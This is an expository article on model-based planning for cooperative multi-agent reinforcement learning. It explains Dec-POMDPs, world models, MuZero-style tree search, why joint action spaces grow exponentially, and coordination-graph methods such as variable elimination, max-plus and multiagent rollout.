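# Model-Based Planning for Many Cooperating Agents: Joint Actions and Long-Horizon State Prediction

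## Cooperative agents, learned models and planning

Model-based planning for cooperative agents uses a learned model of an environment to choose the actions of several agents that share one goal. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, notes that nearly all methods for cooperative teams learn values or behaviour directly from experience, without a model. A model reduces the experience a program needs, because a program that can predict the result of an action need not try it every time.

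### Three robots and three landmarks

Suppose three robots move around a floor with three landmarks, and their task is to have one robot standing on each landmark. The *state* is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, here the positions of the robots and landmarks. Each robot has access only to an *observation*, such as the part of the floor within range of its camera, and not to the whole state. At each time step, every robot chooses an *action* (move north, south, east or west, or stay put), and the three simultaneous choices form a *joint action*. With five actions each, the robots have 5³ = 125 possible joint actions, and this number grows exponentially with the number of robots.

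After each joint action, the whole team receives one number, the *shared reward*. This might be the negative sum of the distances from each landmark to the nearest robot, so that perfect coverage earns zero and anything else earns less. Because the reward depends on where all the robots go, a robot cannot judge its own action without some guess about what the others will do. If two robots are equally close to the same landmark, going there is a good move for either one, but if both go, one trip is wasted.

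A robot's *policy* is the rule that turns its observations so far into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The *value function* gives the total reward the team can expect from a given situation onwards if every robot follows its policy. Later rewards usually count for less, because each reward is multiplied by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its full value.

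### The formal model of a team

Researchers usually describe such a team as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the joint action. "Partially observable" means that the agents do not see the state itself, and "decentralized" that each one acts on its own observations. In Amato's notation a Dec-POMDP has these parts:

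- $\mathbb{I}$, the set of $n$ agents;
- $\mathbb{S}$, the set of states, with a probability distribution over starting states;
- $\mathbb{A}_i$, the actions of agent $i$, which combine into the joint action space $\mathbb{A} = \mathbb{A}_1 \times \dots \times \mathbb{A}_n$;
- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$, the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, the shared reward;
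- $\mathbb{O}_i$, the possible observations of agent $i$;
- $O(\mathbf{a}, s', \mathbf{o})$, the probability that the agents receive the observations $\mathbf{o}$ after $\mathbf{a}$ has led to $s'$;
- $\mathcal{H}$, the number of steps before the task ends, and $\gamma$, the discount factor.

Each agent has a local policy $\pi_i$, which takes as input the agent's own history of actions and observations. The history matters because a landmark that a robot saw three steps ago may since have left its camera's view. A joint policy $\pi$ consists of one local policy per agent, and solving the problem means finding the joint policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

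$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\mathcal{H}-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right]$$

Even small problems have a very large number of possible policies. If each robot's observation takes only two values (landmark in view or not) and the task lasts three steps, a robot can face seven different observation histories. With five actions, it then has 5⁷ = 78,125 deterministic policies, and a team of three robots has about 4.8 × 10¹⁴ joint policies. Solving a finite Dec-POMDP exactly takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas the problem for a single agent that sees the full state can be solved in polynomial time. Full observability would make the robots' problem much easier, since one could compute a single policy from states to joint actions and give each robot its own part, but the joint action space would be just as large.

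### Training together, acting apart

Robots that must act using only their own cameras can learn in a simulator, where the training program can read every position on the floor. This is called *centralized training with decentralized execution*. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) specify that the learning algorithm has access to all the agents' histories and the global state, but each learned policy may depend only on its own agent's history.

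A central controller could also choose the joint action during execution, but it would need fast, reliable communication and would have to choose from the whole joint action space. Alternatively, each robot could learn alone, but its environment would then keep changing because the other robots in it are also learning. Amato describes the mixed arrangement as the most common of the three.

Planning for a team is difficult because the next state depends on what every agent does, so a model of the team's dynamics is by nature centralized. A robot with one camera lacks the inputs to run it. Whether the model runs only in training or also during execution therefore matters as much as how it was learned.

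### Two uses of a world model

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what happens next in an environment, usually given an action. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) define it as a probability distribution over the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the current state and the action. For a team, the action is a joint action, so the model has the form $p(s', \mathbf{o}, r \mid s, \mathbf{a})$. A *rollout* is a future simulated step by step by feeding each prediction back into the model as the next input. The *horizon* of a plan or prediction is the number of steps ahead it covers.

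*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is, and holds that a useful one must predict how the environment changes under intervention. This requires *action-conditioned prediction*, which takes the chosen actions as input. *State-only prediction* predicts future states from the current state alone and leaves the agents' behaviour implicit in the training data. It does not meet this standard, though it may still be a good guide to where a team of agents is heading.

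An agent can use a world model in two main ways. In *decision-time planning*, the agent searches possible futures from its current situation, takes the first action of the best one, observes what happened and searches again. In *background planning*, the model generates imagined experience to train a policy, which the agent then follows without searching. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that decision-time planning is much slower, but can use the same model for a new reward function without retraining.

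Neither decision-time planning nor background planning is always better. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two for single agents in tasks that need quick responses. Background planning did better when both were in their classical forms. Modern forms of decision-time planning did as well or better, partly because they can keep improving a policy at test time.

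The size of a team's joint action space causes different problems for decision-time and background planning. A decision-time search has to compare joint actions before every move. For a simple search that samples $m$ outcomes per action and looks $h$ steps ahead, Murphy gives an amount of computation proportional to $(m|\mathbb{A}|)^h$. With five actions per robot, one outcome per action and three steps, that is 125 action sequences for one robot and nearly two million for three robots planned jointly. Background planning avoids this comparison because each policy supplies its own action at each imagined step, so the model processes only the resulting joint action. The difficulty is instead the model's accuracy, because policies in training will try combinations that the data never contained, and they can learn the wrong thing from unreliable predictions.

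### Monte Carlo tree search and MuZero

A decision-time planner that scored only fixed sequences of actions would lose reward whenever chance affects the outcome. Murphy gives an example with two moves. Going up first leads with equal probability to one of two states. In one, a second "up" gives a reward of 30 and "down" gives nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. Going down first always gives 20. Any fixed sequence that starts with "up" averages 15, so the best fixed plan is to go down. An agent that knows it will see which state it has reached can go up and collect 30 every time. A tree of possible futures can represent this adaptive plan because each node has its own best next action.

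*Monte Carlo tree search* grows such a tree unevenly, searching mostly the promising branches. Nodes are states and branches are actions. Each branch has a visit count $N$, an average value $Q$ and a prior probability $P$, which is a policy's estimate, before any search, of how likely the action is to be good. One pass, or simulation, has four stages.

*Selection* starts at the root, which stands for the current situation, and moves down the tree. At each node it takes the action with the highest score

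$$Q(s,a) + \frac{c\,P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}$$

The constant $c$ sets how much exploration counts. Take $c$ = 1.25 and a node with sixteen visits in all. A joint action with an average value of 0.6, a prior of 0.1 and nine visits scores 0.65. Another with a value of 0.5, a prior of 0.4 and three visits scores 1.0, so the search tries that one next despite its lower average. *Expansion* adds a new node when the path runs off the edge of the tree. *Evaluation* estimates how good the new node is, either by simulating onwards from it or by taking a neural network's estimate of its value. *Backup* then returns along the path, adds one to each visit count, and folds the rewards met on the way and the discounted estimate into each average. After the last pass the agent favours the action at the root with the most visits.

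DeepMind's program AlphaZero used this kind of search to play Go, chess and shogi, but it needed the rules of the game to work out the state that follows each move. Its successor, MuZero, learns a model to use in place of the rules. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists MuZero among the notable decision-time planners. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) build the model from three functions. A representation function turns past observations into a hidden state, which becomes the root of the tree. During expansion, a dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action and returns a reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function then gives the new node's value and the priors for its branches. Each pass calls the dynamics and prediction functions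 at most once each.

MuZero's hidden state need not resemble the environment's real state. Training unrolls the model for five steps along recorded play and adjusts all three functions together, so that predicted rewards match observed rewards, predicted values match later results, and predicted policies match the search's visit counts. The search thus improves the policy, which then gives the next search better priors. MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so its tree branches only on actions and not on chance outcomes such as the two sides of Murphy's coin.

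MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play at the board games using 800 simulations per move, and beat the previous best program in 42 of 57 Atari games using 50. More search at test time kept improving play in Go, but in Atari the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attributed to a less accurate model. On Ms. Pac-Man, the program learned an effective policy with only six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight actions, though it did much better with more simulations.

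Planning this way is much harder for a team. If each branch is a joint action, 50 simulations leave at least 75 of the three robots' 125 root branches unexplored. The search also needs every robot's observations. One way around this is to search only during training and use the results as targets for local policies that later act alone.

### The benchmarks

Most experiments on these methods use a few simulated environments. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of battles from the video game StarCraft II in which each agent controls one unit, sees only its surroundings and fights the game's built-in opponent. Samvelyan and colleagues list scenarios with 2 to 27 allied units and up to 70 actions per agent. Its successor, SMACv2, randomizes team compositions and starting positions in every episode. In the Multi-Agent Particle Environments, simple agents move, interact and sometimes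 communicate on a plane. Google Research Football simulates a football match whose players can be separate agents. Multi-agent MuJoCo divides the joints of one simulated robot among several agents, each of which observes part of the body and applies continuous forces.

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies on SMAC that received only the agent's identity and the time step. These policies did worse overall than ones with normal observations, but at least one of them learned to play well on all but four maps. On many of those maps, a team can largely replay a memorized sequence, which also makes the future easier to forecast. Good long-range prediction on SMAC is therefore weaker evidence of a model's predictive ability than the same result on SMACv2 would be.

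Comparisons between papers need some caution too. Amato cites a 2022 meta-analysis in which Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 papers on cooperative learning. Most tested on a single environment, a third gave no measure of uncertainty, and results for the same algorithm on the same SMAC maps differed substantially between papers.

### Two ways to look ahead

A team that plans with a learned model can handle the joint action space in two ways. One approach keeps the joint action in the plan and reduces the computation needed for the search or the model, for instance by dividing the choice among the agents or by searching only a sample of the combinations. The model's predictions are conditioned on the joint action, so the planner can compare the predicted outcomes of different joint actions.

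The other approach predicts the team's state many steps ahead without searching over the actions that lead there. The prediction may be a single state, a trajectory, or a distribution such as the *successor measure*, which covers the states a policy will visit and discounts later visits. For the three robots, such a planner might predict a robot on every landmark in twenty steps without specifying the moves that bring them there.

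## Why planning over joint actions grows exponentially

Adding one agent with five actions to a team multiplies the number of joint actions by five. A planner with a learned model has to search for a good joint action, learn the model from limited data, and deal with model errors that accumulate over a rollout. These are three separate difficulties, though papers on team planning often give the growth in joint actions as the reason the problem is hard.

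These computational requirements grow at different rates, but papers often fail to distinguish them. In *Revisiting Multi-Agent World Modeling from a Diffusion-Inspired Perspective*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) write that the computation needed to model a whole team centrally grows exponentially with the number of agents. That is true of a table with an entry for every joint action, but a neural network can take a joint action as an input whose length grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

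### The cost of search

When each of $n$ agents has $d$ actions, the team has $d^n$ joint actions. An *open-loop plan* fixes a joint action for each of the next $H$ steps in advance. It contains $nH$ individual choices, so there are $d^{nH}$ such plans. With five actions per agent and a horizon of five steps, the numbers are:

| Agents | Joint actions per step | Open-loop plans over 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
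| 1 | 5 | 3,125 |
| 3 | 125 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 5⁵⁰ ≈ 8.9 × 10³⁴ |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 7.9 × 10⁶⁹ |

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the same counts of joint actions under the name "curse of multi-agents". The count grows much faster with the number of agents than with the number of actions per agent. For three agents with five actions each, doubling the actions per agent to ten multiplies the number of joint actions by 8, while doubling the number of agents to six multiplies it by 125.

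The SMAC map 27m_vs_30m sets 27 Marines, a basic infantry unit, against 30 enemy Marines. A SMAC agent has six basic actions (four moves, stop, and a "no-op" that does nothing) plus one attack for each enemy, according to *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Each Marine therefore has 36 actions, and the team has 36²⁷ ≈ 10⁴² joint actions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Planning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) compares this figure with the roughly 300 actions in Go.

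The figure is an upper bound, because Samvelyan and colleagues allow only dead units to take the no-op action and let units attack only enemies within shooting range. Before the armies meet, each Marine has at most five actions, but there are still up to 5²⁷ ≈ 7.5 × 10¹⁸ combinations.

A planner can often avoid exponential growth with the horizon because many plans pass through the same states. *Tensor-Coord* (Rastogi, 2026) describes three delivery robots on a five-by-five grid, each with seven actions and a plan of twenty steps, which gives 7⁶⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁵⁰ joint plans. If only the robots' positions matter, there are 25³ = 15,625 states. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step and stores the best value for each state. It would evaluate 7³ = 343 joint actions in each state at each of the twenty steps, or about 107 million evaluations.

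This removes the horizon from the exponent, but the number of agents remains. Ten such robots would have 282 million joint actions, and their 25¹⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10¹³ states would also be too many to list.

When function approximation replaces the list of states, the remaining exponential step is choosing the best joint action in a single state. Tkachuk, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Planning in Combinatorial Action Spaces*, isolate this step by assuming an oracle, a subroutine that efficiently returns the joint action with the highest value. With the oracle, a simulator and value functions that are linear in known features, their algorithms need only polynomial computation. For an arbitrary value function, though, the oracle would have to compare all $d^n$ joint actions.

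### Why sampling alone is not a cure

A planner could instead draw a few joint actions from the agents' policies and search only those, as Sampled MuZero and its multi-agent relative MAZero do. Suppose each agent's prior gives probability 0.9 to its part of the best joint action, and the agents' draws are independent. One sample is then the best joint action with probability $0.9^n$, which is 0.73 for 3 agents and 0.06 for 27. The chance that $K$ samples include it is

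$$1 - (1 - 0.9^n)^K$$

For 27 agents, seven samples include the best joint action about a third of the time, and it takes 50 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of including it. If the priors assign a probability of only 0.8 to each agent's best action, the same 95 per cent chance takes more than 1,200 samples.

Failing to sample the best joint action may not matter much. On average, 2.7 of the 27 agents in a sample don't take their best actions, and if each of these mistakes hurts the team only slightly, the sampled joint action is nearly as good as the best one. With priors this accurate, a planner could also skip sampling and give every agent its most probable action.

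Sampling is much less likely to find the best joint action when the priors are wrong, which is when search is most useful. Suppose the best joint action requires a coordinated move by two Marines, whose priors each give their part a probability of 0.05, while the other 25 Marines take actions with a prior probability of 0.9. A single draw produces this joint action with probability 0.05² × 0.9²⁵, or about 1 in 5,600.

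Methods that learn without searching have a related difficulty. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites a result by Lowe and colleagues that, when agents choose between two actions with equal probability, the chance that a policy update based on one sample goes in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents.

With continuous actions, the number of possible joint actions is infinite, and random sampling still fails. If each of the $n$ agents controls $k$ motors, the joint action has $nk$ dimensions, so the dimension grows only linearly with the number of agents. But if a good joint action needs every motor setting to fall within a particular fifth of its range, a uniform random draw succeeds with probability $0.2^{nk}$. With one motor per agent, that is 1 in 125 for three agents and 1 in 9,765,625 for ten, the same odds as guessing the right one of five discrete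 actions for every agent.

If the model is differentiable, a planner can do better than blind sampling, because the gradient of the predicted reward shows how to adjust all $nk$ settings at once. But following a gradient usually leads only to a nearby optimum. Two robots that meet in a corridor might both pass on the left or both on the right, and a search that starts near the worse arrangement tends to stay there.

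### The cost of learning a model

For $n$ agents with $d$ actions each, a table of transitions has $|\mathbb{S}| \times d^n$ rows, one for each combination of a state and a joint action. Ten agents with five actions each need 9.8 million rows per state. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that in some high-dimensional problems a learner cannot explore every pair of state and joint action.

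A neural network does not need separate rows. It can take each agent's action as a block of $d$ numbers, all zero except one, so the joint action occupies $nd$ inputs, or 972 for the 27 Marines. *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2023) points out that the logarithm of the number of joint actions grows only linearly with the number of agents. Specifying one joint action for the Marines therefore takes only about 140 bits. However, an arbitrary function of the joint action can have a different value for every combination, so describing it takes exponentially many parameters.

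A network of practical size can represent only functions with some regularity, and its predictions for new joint actions depend on which regularities it has learned. The hard part is predicting the results of joint actions that are absent from the data. Even ignoring the state, a million recorded steps contain at most about a tenth of the joint actions of ten agents, and about one in 10³⁶ of the Marines' joint actions.

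Suppose the data include many steps in which robot A enters a doorway and many in which robot B does, but none in which both enter together. A network might combine the two effects and predict that both robots get through, when they would actually collide. More data of the same kind would not correct the mistake. Searching over millions of joint actions makes such mistakes more harmful, because the action with the highest predicted reward is often one whose reward the model overestimates.

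The number of action combinations the data must cover depends on how many agents interact at once. If the outcome is a sum of effects that each involve at most two agents, the data need to cover only pairs of actions. Ten agents with five actions each have 45 × 25 = 1,125 such pairs. If effects involve three agents, there are 120 × 125 = 15,000 combinations.

Planning can be hard even when the model is easy to learn. Suppose each robot chooses one of three radio channels, and the team loses a point for every neighbouring pair on the same channel. The reward has one simple term per pair, but deciding whether the team can avoid every loss is the three-colouring problem for graphs, which is NP-complete. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives the rule of thumb that hard planning limits what can be achieved with any amount of data, while the number of samples needed is the limit when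 planning is easy.

Some algorithms avoid the exponential need for data by never learning a function of the joint action. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) describes theoretical work in which each agent learns only its own quantities, such as its policy and state values. The proofs depend on a table of states, so they do not extend directly to large problems. These methods also do not learn the joint model that a planner needs to compare joint actions.

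### Errors over long rollouts

In a rollout, the error in each prediction becomes part of the next input. Suppose the model adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ per step, and the environment's dynamics multiply any difference between two states by at most $L$. If $e_t$ is the error after $t$ steps, then $e_{t+1} \le L e_t + \varepsilon$, and after $H$ steps

$$e_H \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1})$$

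Over 15 steps, this bound is 15$\varepsilon$ when $L$ = 1, about 72$\varepsilon$ when $L$ = 1.2, and less than 5$\varepsilon$ when $L$ = 0.8. Depending on the environment, the error can grow linearly, grow exponentially or level off. The formula does not contain $d^n$. The bound also assumes that the model stays accurate in every state the rollout reaches, which becomes less likely as the rollout drifts from the training data.

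More agents mean more predictions that can go wrong. If a model predicts each agent's next observation correctly 99 per cent of the time, independently, a 15-step rollout has a 0.86 probability of containing no mistakes with one agent and 0.22 with ten. Interaction makes this worse, because a mistake about one agent can cause mistakes about others. If each wrongly predicted agent caused the model to mispredict one more agent at each step, a single mistake would spread to all 27 Marines within five steps.

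Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Models as Agents*, analyse this spread for teams in which a separate local model predicts each agent's observations. They bound the difference between the return $J(\pi)$ that a joint policy earns in the environment and the return $J^{\hat{P}}(\pi)$ that the models predict for it:

$$\left|J(\pi) - J^{\hat{P}}(\pi)\right| \le \frac{R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(2\epsilon_\pi + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^t \epsilon_{m_t}\right)$$

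Here $R_{max}$ is the largest reward, $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and $\epsilon_{m_t}$ is the models' error at step $t$ of the rollout. The error at each step depends on the joint observation that all the local models produced at the previous step. The bound is loose. With non-negative rewards and γ = 0.99, it exceeds the largest possible difference unless the bracketed expression is below 0.01. It is more useful as an argument for training models on accumulated error.

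Wu and colleagues tested this idea on the SMAC map 2c_vs_64zg, using a method that selects predictions for low error over several steps. Its errors were slightly larger over the first two steps than those of models trained only on one-step accuracy, but accumulated much more slowly afterwards. The evidence is limited because a neural network estimated the errors and the map has only two agents.

Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou (2025) say in *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that planning horizons feasible for one agent often become infeasible for many.

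A model can instead predict several steps ahead directly, without taking its own predictions as input. *Towards a Simple Approach to Multi-step Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, 2018) reported preliminary results on the Atari game Breakout, in which such a model predicted later frames better than a one-step model did. For a team, an action-conditioned model of this kind takes $H$ joint actions as input at once. Each state then has $d^{nH}$ possible inputs, so the model accumulates less error, but its inputs are harder to cover with training data.

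### What partial observability adds

All three difficulties arise even when every agent sees the full state. Boutilier (1996) calls this case a multiagent Markov decision process in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*. Fully observed problems can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the problem's description, but a description that lists every joint action is already exponential in the number of agents, so the solution time still grows exponentially as agents are added.

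Separate observations create a different difficulty. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that, for any fixed number of agents from two upwards, it is NEXP-complete to decide whether a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has a joint policy that earns at least a given reward. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. The result rules out any polynomial-time algorithm and is the reason to expect doubly exponential running time in the worst case. It holds even for two agents, which have only 25 joint actions if each has five actions, so a large joint action space cannot be the cause.

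The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles can fill a large square grid so that all neighbouring tiles match. In the task, the environment picks two grid positions at random and reveals one to each agent, one bit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its own position. The team loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid tiling, for instance if the positions are adjacent and the tiles clash.

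Neither agent knows the other's position, so each needs a suitable answer for every position, and its policy is therefore a complete tiling. The team's expected loss can be zero only if a valid tiling exists. On a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, each agent receives 20 informative bits, but its policy must cover more than a million positions. A controller that saw both positions would only need to find two compatible tiles.

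Comparison with other problems confirms that the added difficulty comes from the agents' separate information. For a single agent that cannot see the full state, the corresponding problem is PSPACE-complete, so exact algorithms take exponential rather than doubly exponential time. With three or more agents, the decentralized problem remains NEXP-complete even if their combined observations always reveal the state. Over an infinite horizon, no algorithm can solve every case, but that is already true for a single agent with partial observations.

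These are worst-case results about exact solutions, so they do not rule out good approximate policies. But they mean that a more efficient search over joint actions solves only part of the problem when agents must act on their own observations.

### When the growth is harmless

The number of joint actions does not matter if the agents do not interact. Suppose each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, each agent sees its own state, and the team's reward is a sum of individual rewards. The problem then splits into $n$ separate ones, so ten agents with five actions each need 50 comparisons per step instead of 9.8 million. The condition on the reward matters as much as the one on state transitions, because three robots that never touch still have to coordinate if the reward depends on covering three different landmarks.

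The planner also has fewer joint actions to compare when agents interact only in small groups. If the ten agents form five pairs and each agent affects only its own pair, the planner compares 25 joint actions per pair, or 125 in total. Interchangeable agents also reduce the number of comparisons. If ten identical drones start from the same place and only the number choosing each action matters, the planner compares 1,001 distinct outcomes.

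Liu and colleagues observe that in many environments agents decide independently most of the time and need to collaborate only occasionally. For example, two robots at opposite ends of a floor can plan their next moves separately, but once both approach the same doorway, a planner has to compare their 25 joint actions.

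## Dividing the joint choice among the agents

If the agents' choices affect one another in a simple enough way, a planner with an accurate model can split the joint choice into many smaller ones instead of comparing every joint action. It can use the fact that agents interact only with their neighbours, let the agents choose in turn, treat interchangeable agents as a single population, or decide only which agent goes to which target. These methods generally start from a model that a designer has supplied, usually as a simulator, and most need a central planner with access to every agent's state.

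### Coordination graphs

A *coordination graph* has one node for each agent and an edge between any two agents whose actions affect each other's value. In a given state, the team's value is then a sum over agents and edges:

$$Q(\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i Q_i(a_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} Q_{ij}(a_i, a_j)$$

For ten agents in a chain, with five actions each, nine tables of 25 values replace one table of 9.8 million. The planner still has to find the joint action with the highest sum. It cannot take the best entry of each table, because the tables overlap. For example, agent 2's action appears in its table with agent 1 and in its table with agent 3.

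*Variable elimination* solves this problem exactly by removing one agent at a time. Suppose three robots stand in a line, each can go left (L) or right (R), and only neighbours affect each other. The pairs have these values:

| Actions of the pair | Robots 1 and 2 | Robots 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| L, L | 4 | 0 |
| L, R | 0 | 2 |
| R, L | 1 | 5 |
| R, R | 3 | 1 |

The planner first eliminates robot 1 by finding its best reply to each action of robot 2. Robot 1 should go left if robot 2 goes left, for a value of 4, and right if robot 2 goes right, for a value of 3. The planner then does the same for robot 3, which should go right if robot 2 goes left, for a value of 2, and left if robot 2 goes right, for a value of 5. The team gets 4 + 2 = 6 if robot 2 goes left and 3 + 5 = 8 if it goes right, so robot 2 goes right. Following their stored replies, robot 1 goes right and robot 3 goes left.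 Robots 1 and 2 alone would get their highest value by both going left, but the best joint action does not include that pair.

If each robot has five actions, eliminating robots 1 and 3 takes 25 evaluations each and choosing an action for robot 2 takes five, for a total of 55 instead of 125. A chain of ten robots needs 230 evaluations instead of 9.8 million.

The order of elimination matters. Robot 2's best action depends on both of its neighbours, so eliminating it first produces a table of the highest total that the two pairs can reach for every combination of $a_1$ and $a_3$. Filling this table takes 125 evaluations, no fewer than enumeration, and the table adds an edge between robots 1 and 3. The *induced width* $w$ of an elimination order is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has when the planner eliminates it, counting the added edges. The largest step takes $d^{w+1}$ evaluations.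 The width is 1 for a chain that the planner eliminates from the ends, 2 for a ring of any size, and $n-1$ for a team in which everyone interacts with everyone, where the method offers no advantage over enumeration. Choosing radio channels for a dense network of robots therefore remains hard, even though each penalty involves only two robots.

### Max-plus message passing

*Max-plus* is an approximate alternative that sends messages along the edges of the graph. A message from agent $i$ to agent $j$ contains one number for each action of agent $j$. The number is the most that agent $i$ and the agents behind it can contribute if $j$ takes that action:

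$$m_{i \to j}(a_j) = \max_{a_i}\left[S_{i \to j}(a_i) + Q_{ij}(a_i, a_j)\right]$$

Here $S_{i \to j}(a_i)$ is agent $i$'s own value $Q_i(a_i)$ plus the messages about $a_i$ from all its neighbours except $j$. When the messages stop changing, or after a fixed number of rounds, each agent takes the action that maximizes the sum of its own value and its incoming messages.

In the three-robot example, robot 1's message to robot 2 is 4 for left and 3 for right, and robot 3's message is 2 for left and 5 for right. Robot 2 adds these, again gets 6 for left and 8 for right, and goes right. With robot 2's messages back, robot 1 has totals of 6 for left and 8 for right, and robot 3 has 8 for left and 6 for right. Robot 1 therefore goes right and robot 3 goes left, which is the same joint action as before.

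On a graph without cycles, max-plus messages converge after finitely many rounds and, barring ties, give the best joint action. In a graph with cycles, an agent's message can travel around a loop and be counted again as new information. Max-plus then has no general guarantee of converging or finding the best joint action, though it often works well in practice. The computation per round grows only with the number of edges. The planner can also stop after any round and use the current answer, whereas variable elimination gives no usable answer until it finishes.

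### Tree search with values for pairs

Amato and Oliehoek developed a version of Monte Carlo tree search that keeps its visit counts and average values for each local combination of actions in a coordination graph, and not for each joint action. In a chain of ten agents, one simulated joint action updates the statistics of nine pairs of actions, and each of those pairs recurs in many other joint actions. The search therefore learns something about joint actions that it has never tried. To choose the next one to simulate, it maximizes the sum

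$$\sum_e \left[Q_e(s, \mathbf{a}_e) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s, \mathbf{a}_e)}}\right]$$

in which $\mathbf{a}_e$ contains the actions of the agents joined by edge $e$, and the square root is a bonus for combinations with few visits.

Amato and Oliehoek used variable elimination for this maximization. Choudhury, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs*, replaced it with max-plus. An exploration bonus included in the max-plus messages accumulates if the graph has cycles. In a triangle of agents, for example, it is counted again every three rounds. They therefore added exploration bonuses only after the last round. In their tests on small teams, a bonus for each agent's individual action was enough, and adding bonuses for pairs made little difference.

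The first benchmark was a computer network in which each agent decides whether to reboot one machine, and a dead machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail. With more than eight agents, ordinary tree search exhausted the computer's 128 gigabytes of memory. Both versions with a coordination graph handled larger networks and earned similar rewards. For a ring of 32 machines, max-plus took about 16 seconds per decision and variable elimination took about 35.

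The second benchmark was a team of delivery drones, each with ten actions. The planner drew an edge between two drones when they were close to each other or shared a goal region, so the graph changed as they moved. With eight drones, max-plus took about one second per decision and variable elimination took about 40 seconds. Variable elimination and ordinary tree search ran out of memory on larger teams, while the max-plus planner completed the task with 48 drones, which have 10⁴⁸ joint actions. Each drone in the 48-drone graphs had 11.8 neighbours on average, so the result does not depend on the graph being very sparse.

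*Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (Galesloot, Simão and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea when no agent sees the full state but all of them send their observations to a central planner. The planner must then maintain a *belief*, a probability distribution over states, which it represents with a set of sampled states called particles. After each step, it gives more weight to the particles that make the observations most likely. This becomes harder as the team grows, because fewer particles match every agent's observation. If a particle has an independent 50% chance of matching each agent's observation, it has about a one in a thousand chance of matching those of all ten agents in a team of ten.

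To fix this, Galesloot and colleagues kept a separate set of particles for each edge and weighted it using only the observations of the two agents that the edge connects. This keeps more particles useful, but no single set can represent a belief that depends on every agent's observations. With these changes, the planners handled 64 agents in a firefighting task where earlier planners had handled 10. In a task where rovers collect rock samples, the number rose from two to six. The firefighters stand in a line and have only two actions each, whereas the rovers move around and may need to coordinate with any other rover.

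A designer has to specify the graph, and the planner can't account for an interaction if its edge is missing. For the rovers, Galesloot and colleagues imposed a line or a set of pairs, although the task has no such structure. This arbitrary graph still helped when there were many agents, but planning over whole joint actions gave better results when there were few. Of the maximization methods, variable elimination did best with the rovers, while max-plus got much higher rewards in firefighting.

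### Choosing one agent at a time

A planner can also divide the choice without knowing which agents interact. In *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, Bertsekas (2019) starts from a *base policy*, any simple rule that tells every agent what to do, and improves the actions one agent at a time. This method, called multiagent rollout, evaluates each option using rollouts under the base policy.

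Let $Q^{\pi}(s, \mathbf{a})$ be the total reward that the team can expect if it takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ and follows the base policy $\pi$ from then on. For three agents, the planner computes

$$\tilde{a}_1 = \arg\max_{a_1} Q^{\pi}(s, a_1, \pi_2(s), \pi_3(s))$$
$$\tilde{a}_2 = \arg\max_{a_2} Q^{\pi}(s, \tilde{a}_1, a_2, \pi_3(s))$$
$$\tilde{a}_3 = \arg\max_{a_3} Q^{\pi}(s, \tilde{a}_1, \tilde{a}_2, a_3)$$

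The agents choose their actions one at a time. Each picks its best action given the actions earlier agents have just chosen, assuming that later agents will follow the base policy. The team then carries out the joint action and repeats the procedure at the next step.

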